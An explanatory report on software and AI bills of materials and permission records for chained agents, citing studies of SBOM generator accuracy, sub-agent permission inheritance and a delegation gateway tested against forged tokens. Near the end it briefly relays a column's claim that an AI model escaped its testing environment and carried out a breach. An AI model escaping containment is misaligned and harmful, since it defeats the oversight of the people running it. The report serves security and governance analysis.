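In other cases a field exists but stays empty. The 2021 US baseline for SBOMs already included each component's supplier. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used generators (Syft, Trivy and cdxgen) on 3,326 JavaScript and Rust projects, and none of the generators filled in the supplier for any component.

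A completed field may contain an unverified guess. cdxgen uses file names to identify libraries that developers copied into a project by hand. In one case it recorded part of a comment as a component called "for@license". cdxgen gives such guesses its lowest confidence score, 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lockfile. A program that reads only names and versions would treat guesses and lockfile entries alike.

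The most avoidable loss occurs when one program drops a value that an earlier one has verified. JavaScript lockfiles normally contain a digest for each package, which the package manager checks during installation. In Prado and colleagues' tests on the same JavaScript projects, cdxgen's SBOMs had digests for 98.2% of components, while those from Syft and Trivy had none. A similar loss occurs when agent A checks the user's token and then calls agent B with the company's general service key.

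### How accurate BOM generators are

Prado and colleagues created a fresh lockfile for each project and compared it with the generators' output:

| | Syft | Trivy | cdxgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages listed | 43.8% | 32.7% | 98.7% |
| Rust packages listed | 100% | 83.9% | 99.3% |

The JavaScript figures for Syft and Trivy look worse than they are because both programs usually omit packages that only developers use, such as testing tools. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. Omitting development packages is reasonable in a list of what a customer receives, but attackers have targeted them too. The SBOM standards don't specify which packages belong in the list.

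When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A vulnerability search on an empty SBOM finds nothing, and a hurried reader could conclude that the software has no known vulnerabilities. For Rust projects without lockfiles, cdxgen matched only 3.2% of the packages.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) studied 2,414 repositories in four languages and found that generators gave accurate and consistent results when they had lockfiles. Both studies therefore support requiring a lockfile for any SBOM that a company intends to rely on.

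Results are much less consistent on repositories as developers leave them. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six generators on 3,287 repositories in October 2024 and newer versions of the generators on the same repositories a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. In the first round, pairs of generators agreed on an average of 7.84% of packages for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. Agreement was no better in the second round. Even old and new versions of the same generator agreed on only about half of the packages, so an upgrade alone could change A's SBOM substantially.

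Wang and colleagues also tested the generators on 100 Python projects with known dependencies. The best generator found 58.50% of the dependencies and produced a usable SBOM for only 36 projects. This was partly because the projects specified no version for 74.4% of their dependencies.

GitHub generates SBOMs for the projects it hosts. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 of them and found that none listed a supplier. The share that gave a version for every direct dependency was 98.8% for Swift, 41.4% for Java and 29.9% for Python. GitHub's generator also leaves out everything beneath a component whose version is unknown. If it listed the charting tool's axiskit library without a version, the vulnerable glyphread library beneath it would not appear.

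AI BOMs have larger gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an OWASP generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7.

| Information | Share of AI BOMs that included it |
|---|---|
| Fields that the format requires | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
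| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Autonomy | 0% |

The zeros may be partly due to the generator, which could have missed information that developers gave elsewhere in a model's documentation. Better-documented models did have more complete files. Technical limitations appeared in 49.04% of AI BOMs for models with both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.16% for models with neither.

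### What sub-agents inherit

An agent can also lose records inside one company when it creates a sub-agent for part of its task. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph's default behaviour by replacing the model with a script that requested tools outside its task, and the calls succeeded. They then read the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits there either. By default, none of the three provided any of eight protections, including narrower permissions at each hand-over, short-lived credentials and a tamper-evident log.

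Developers can add these protections themselves, and the frameworks' makers don't present them as authorisation systems. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, so they have an interest in the result. But they cite separate research that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits.

Some agents place partial limits on delegation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode creates sub-agents. A sub-agent inherits its parent's prohibitions but none of its other permission rules. By default it cannot create sub-agents of its own. A developer can lift this ban, but OpenCode then has no numeric limit on depth, so there would be no setting for the user's limit of two further delegations. The sub-agent also returns only its final text. If it drew the chart, the tool's version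 would reach the parent only if the sub-agent's model happened to include it in that text.

Even when a framework lets the parent agent set permissions, the parent's model may choose them badly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites the AuthBench benchmark, on which coding agents often withheld permissions a task needed and granted ones it did not need. The paper proposes training agents on Agent Skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of task, to teach them which tools and files a subtask needs. On a benchmark of agents that manage sub-agents, this training made permissions more precise and also raised the task completion rate.

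An agent can receive data it was never authorised to see, even when the permissions are set correctly. O'Reilly calls it a "ghost permission" when a finance assistant sends customer records to a summarising agent that no policy allowed to see them. If A copied its whole conversation to a sub-agent, it could expose the ledger in the same way. A short request would expose less but might leave out the deadline and the "confidential" label.

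### Why suppliers disclose so little

B's firm could fill many of these gaps by sending better records, but it has reasons not to. Developers of many of the largest commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. This information is therefore hardest to get for the models that companies use most. B's firm might also keep the name of C's deployer secret so that customers can't hire that company directly.

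Disclosure can also create a security risk, because a list of B's tools and permissions would show an attacker which weakness was worth exploiting. This is a stronger reason to withhold an agent BOM than an SBOM, since an attacker can often identify a published program's libraries by analysing the file, but cannot see the permissions of an agent on someone else's server. B's firm could reduce the risk by sharing the list only under a confidentiality agreement.

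Cost is a further obstacle. Friedman and Leiserson warn that, without an agreed minimum, suppliers may invest too little in transparency or spend money collecting data of little use. If each customer wants a different format, the supplier has to convert the same information repeatedly.

Buyers also put little pressure on suppliers to disclose information. According to the memo, buyers struggle to ask for anything specific because there is no common list of what an AI BOM should contain. A supplier that volunteers an awkward fact may then lose work to a competitor that discloses nothing.

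### The supply and demand proposals

Friedman and Leiserson propose working on supply and demand at the same time. On the supply side, a neutral non-profit would bring model developers, customers, researchers and government agencies together to agree on the minimum contents of an AI BOM. Friedman and Leiserson consider the G7's list unsuitable as a minimum because it is not mandatory and has open-ended entries such as "security controls".

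Their own starting list is shorter, covering the name, version, licence, supplier and digest (or a similar reference) of each model and dataset, plus the dataset's sensitivity and a few other details. Each item should be easy for suppliers to obtain, useful to customers when a new threat appears, and recorded in the same way by different companies. Like CISA, they want suppliers to record anything unknown or withheld. The memo's draft law would give officials 540 days to settle the list and another 180 to start requiring AI BOMs in government contracts.

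Customers and regulators could start now by requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory and use it to answer questions, such as whether a new vulnerability affects a product or whether the product contains a particular company's components. Both duties have precedents. The payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of software components, and a US law requires government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies.

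A customer who never sees the inventory has to trust the supplier's answers. Friedman and Leiserson suggest relying on contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification. They also warn that suppliers will face many incompatible versions of AI BOMs if customers demand them before anyone agrees on the contents, and that the work may remain an academic exercise if experts agree on the contents but nobody demands AI BOMs.

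The memo's draft contract clause covers tools and services as well as software, models and data, so the company could adapt it for B's firm now. B's firm would then have to know whether its usual services include a vulnerable charting tool. The clause applies to components built into a system or configured as part of it, so it might not cover C if B found C during the task. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AI BOM cannot capture what a system is doing at a given moment, and they consider the methods for tracking this too immature to require of everyone.

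### The paperwork objection

A critic could still argue that more metadata mostly means more files that nobody checks, and results from Zhou and colleagues support that view. In a case study, they gave vulnerability scanners accurate SBOMs and checked the resulting alerts by hand. They found that 92.0% of the alerts were false positives, mainly because the programs never ran the vulnerable code. Analysing which functions each program called removed 61.9% of these false positives. Even if that analysis kept every genuine alert, about four out of five of the remaining alerts would still be false, and people tend to stop reading lists like that.

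Metadata can also create a false sense of safety. Every generator Wang and colleagues tested filled in all the fields the SBOM formats require, yet none got more than 20% of licences right on the Python projects. They call this an "illusion of completeness". Agents would add to the problem, because some of their records need updating with every task instead of every release. Even with a complete AI BOM, a signed model and an attested charting tool, C could still send the ledger figures to the wrong company.

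Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work, concedes part of this. He and Leiserson write that AI BOMs "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve customer supply chain security", and that the benefit comes when someone uses the data to respond to a new risk. Friedman returned to the subject in a November 2026 podcast, which *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces as a discussion of what organisations should do with SBOM data once they have it.

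If that is the purpose, an SBOM that nobody opens for eleven months could still be worth having when a serious flaw becomes public, provided the list is accurate and a program can search it.

The evidence that inventories speed up incident response is weak, however. In a 2026 SC Media column, Dana Simberkoff, chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, recalls how hard it was for companies to find the component affected by Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. That shows how difficult the search is without an inventory, but not how much time an incomplete one would save. Simberkoff argues that AI SBOMs would also have helped after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model reportedly escaped its testing environment and carried out a breach. Neither the column nor Friedman and Leiserson's memo compares response times with and without an inventory.

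A company could measure the inventory's benefit by picking a library at random and timing two teams, one with the inventory and one without, as they find every affected agent. It could then check both answers against the installed files.

The paperwork objection is convincing for fields that no person or program uses, but much weaker for records that a program checks before it acts. A program that blocks a call because of a data label, or rejects a changed tool because its digest no longer matches, can protect the ledger even if nobody reads the label or digest.

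### A minimum set for the company's own agents

The company could therefore keep only the records that a program checks before an action or that an investigator would search after a leak. If it ran all three agents itself, this set would be enough to start with:

| Record | Existing part | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier, user and purpose | Signed internal token | Links every action to the job and allows cancellation |
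| Permitted actions, readers, expiry time and delegations left | The same token, with a gateway in front of the tools | Blocks calls outside the limits |
| Spending so far | Account in the gateway | Blocks a call that would exceed $5 |
| Data label | Ledger connector and agent host | Lets the gateway compare the data with the permitted readers |
| Tool digests, with the model's name and version | Lockfile, stored tool definitions and model provider's responses | Reveals a changed tool and shows which model the provider reported |
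| SBOM for each release | Generator with a lockfile | Finds agents with a vulnerable library |
| Log of each hand-over | Signed gateway log | Reconstructs the chain |

O'Reilly recommends starting with a map of which agents call which others and with what permissions. The software that coordinates the agents can then give each sub-agent less access than its parent. It can also log who started the task, what permissions the parent passed on and what each sub-agent accessed.

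Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a gateway of this kind in about 160 lines of Python, and each check took 2.6 microseconds. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with its parent's full token could reach all 8,100 possible actions, because that token allowed everything. A compromised sub-agent behind the gateway could reach 1.5 on average, which shows that the limits held. The gateway also resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. It failed when an attacker with a stolen token could pose as the agent it was issued to, so the company would also have to protect each agent's identity. The code is not public, so the company would have to write or buy its own gateway.

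Once outside companies take part, the set depends on their cooperation:

| Outside party | What the company would need from it |
|---|---|
| Model provider | A signed statement of which model version answered, and how long the provider keeps the inputs |
| B's firm | An SBOM or prompt answers about its components, a shared set of data labels, and a promise to ask before involving another company |
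| C's deployer | The same terms in its contract with B's firm, and a signed record of each hand-over and output |
| Charting vendor | A package that runs on the company's own machines, with a record of how the vendor built it |

The company can shorten this list by sending out less data. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example, in which an agent preparing a report can either process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. If B's firm refused the company's terms, A could send the firm invented figures in the same layout and have the company's own software redraw the finished chart with the real ones.
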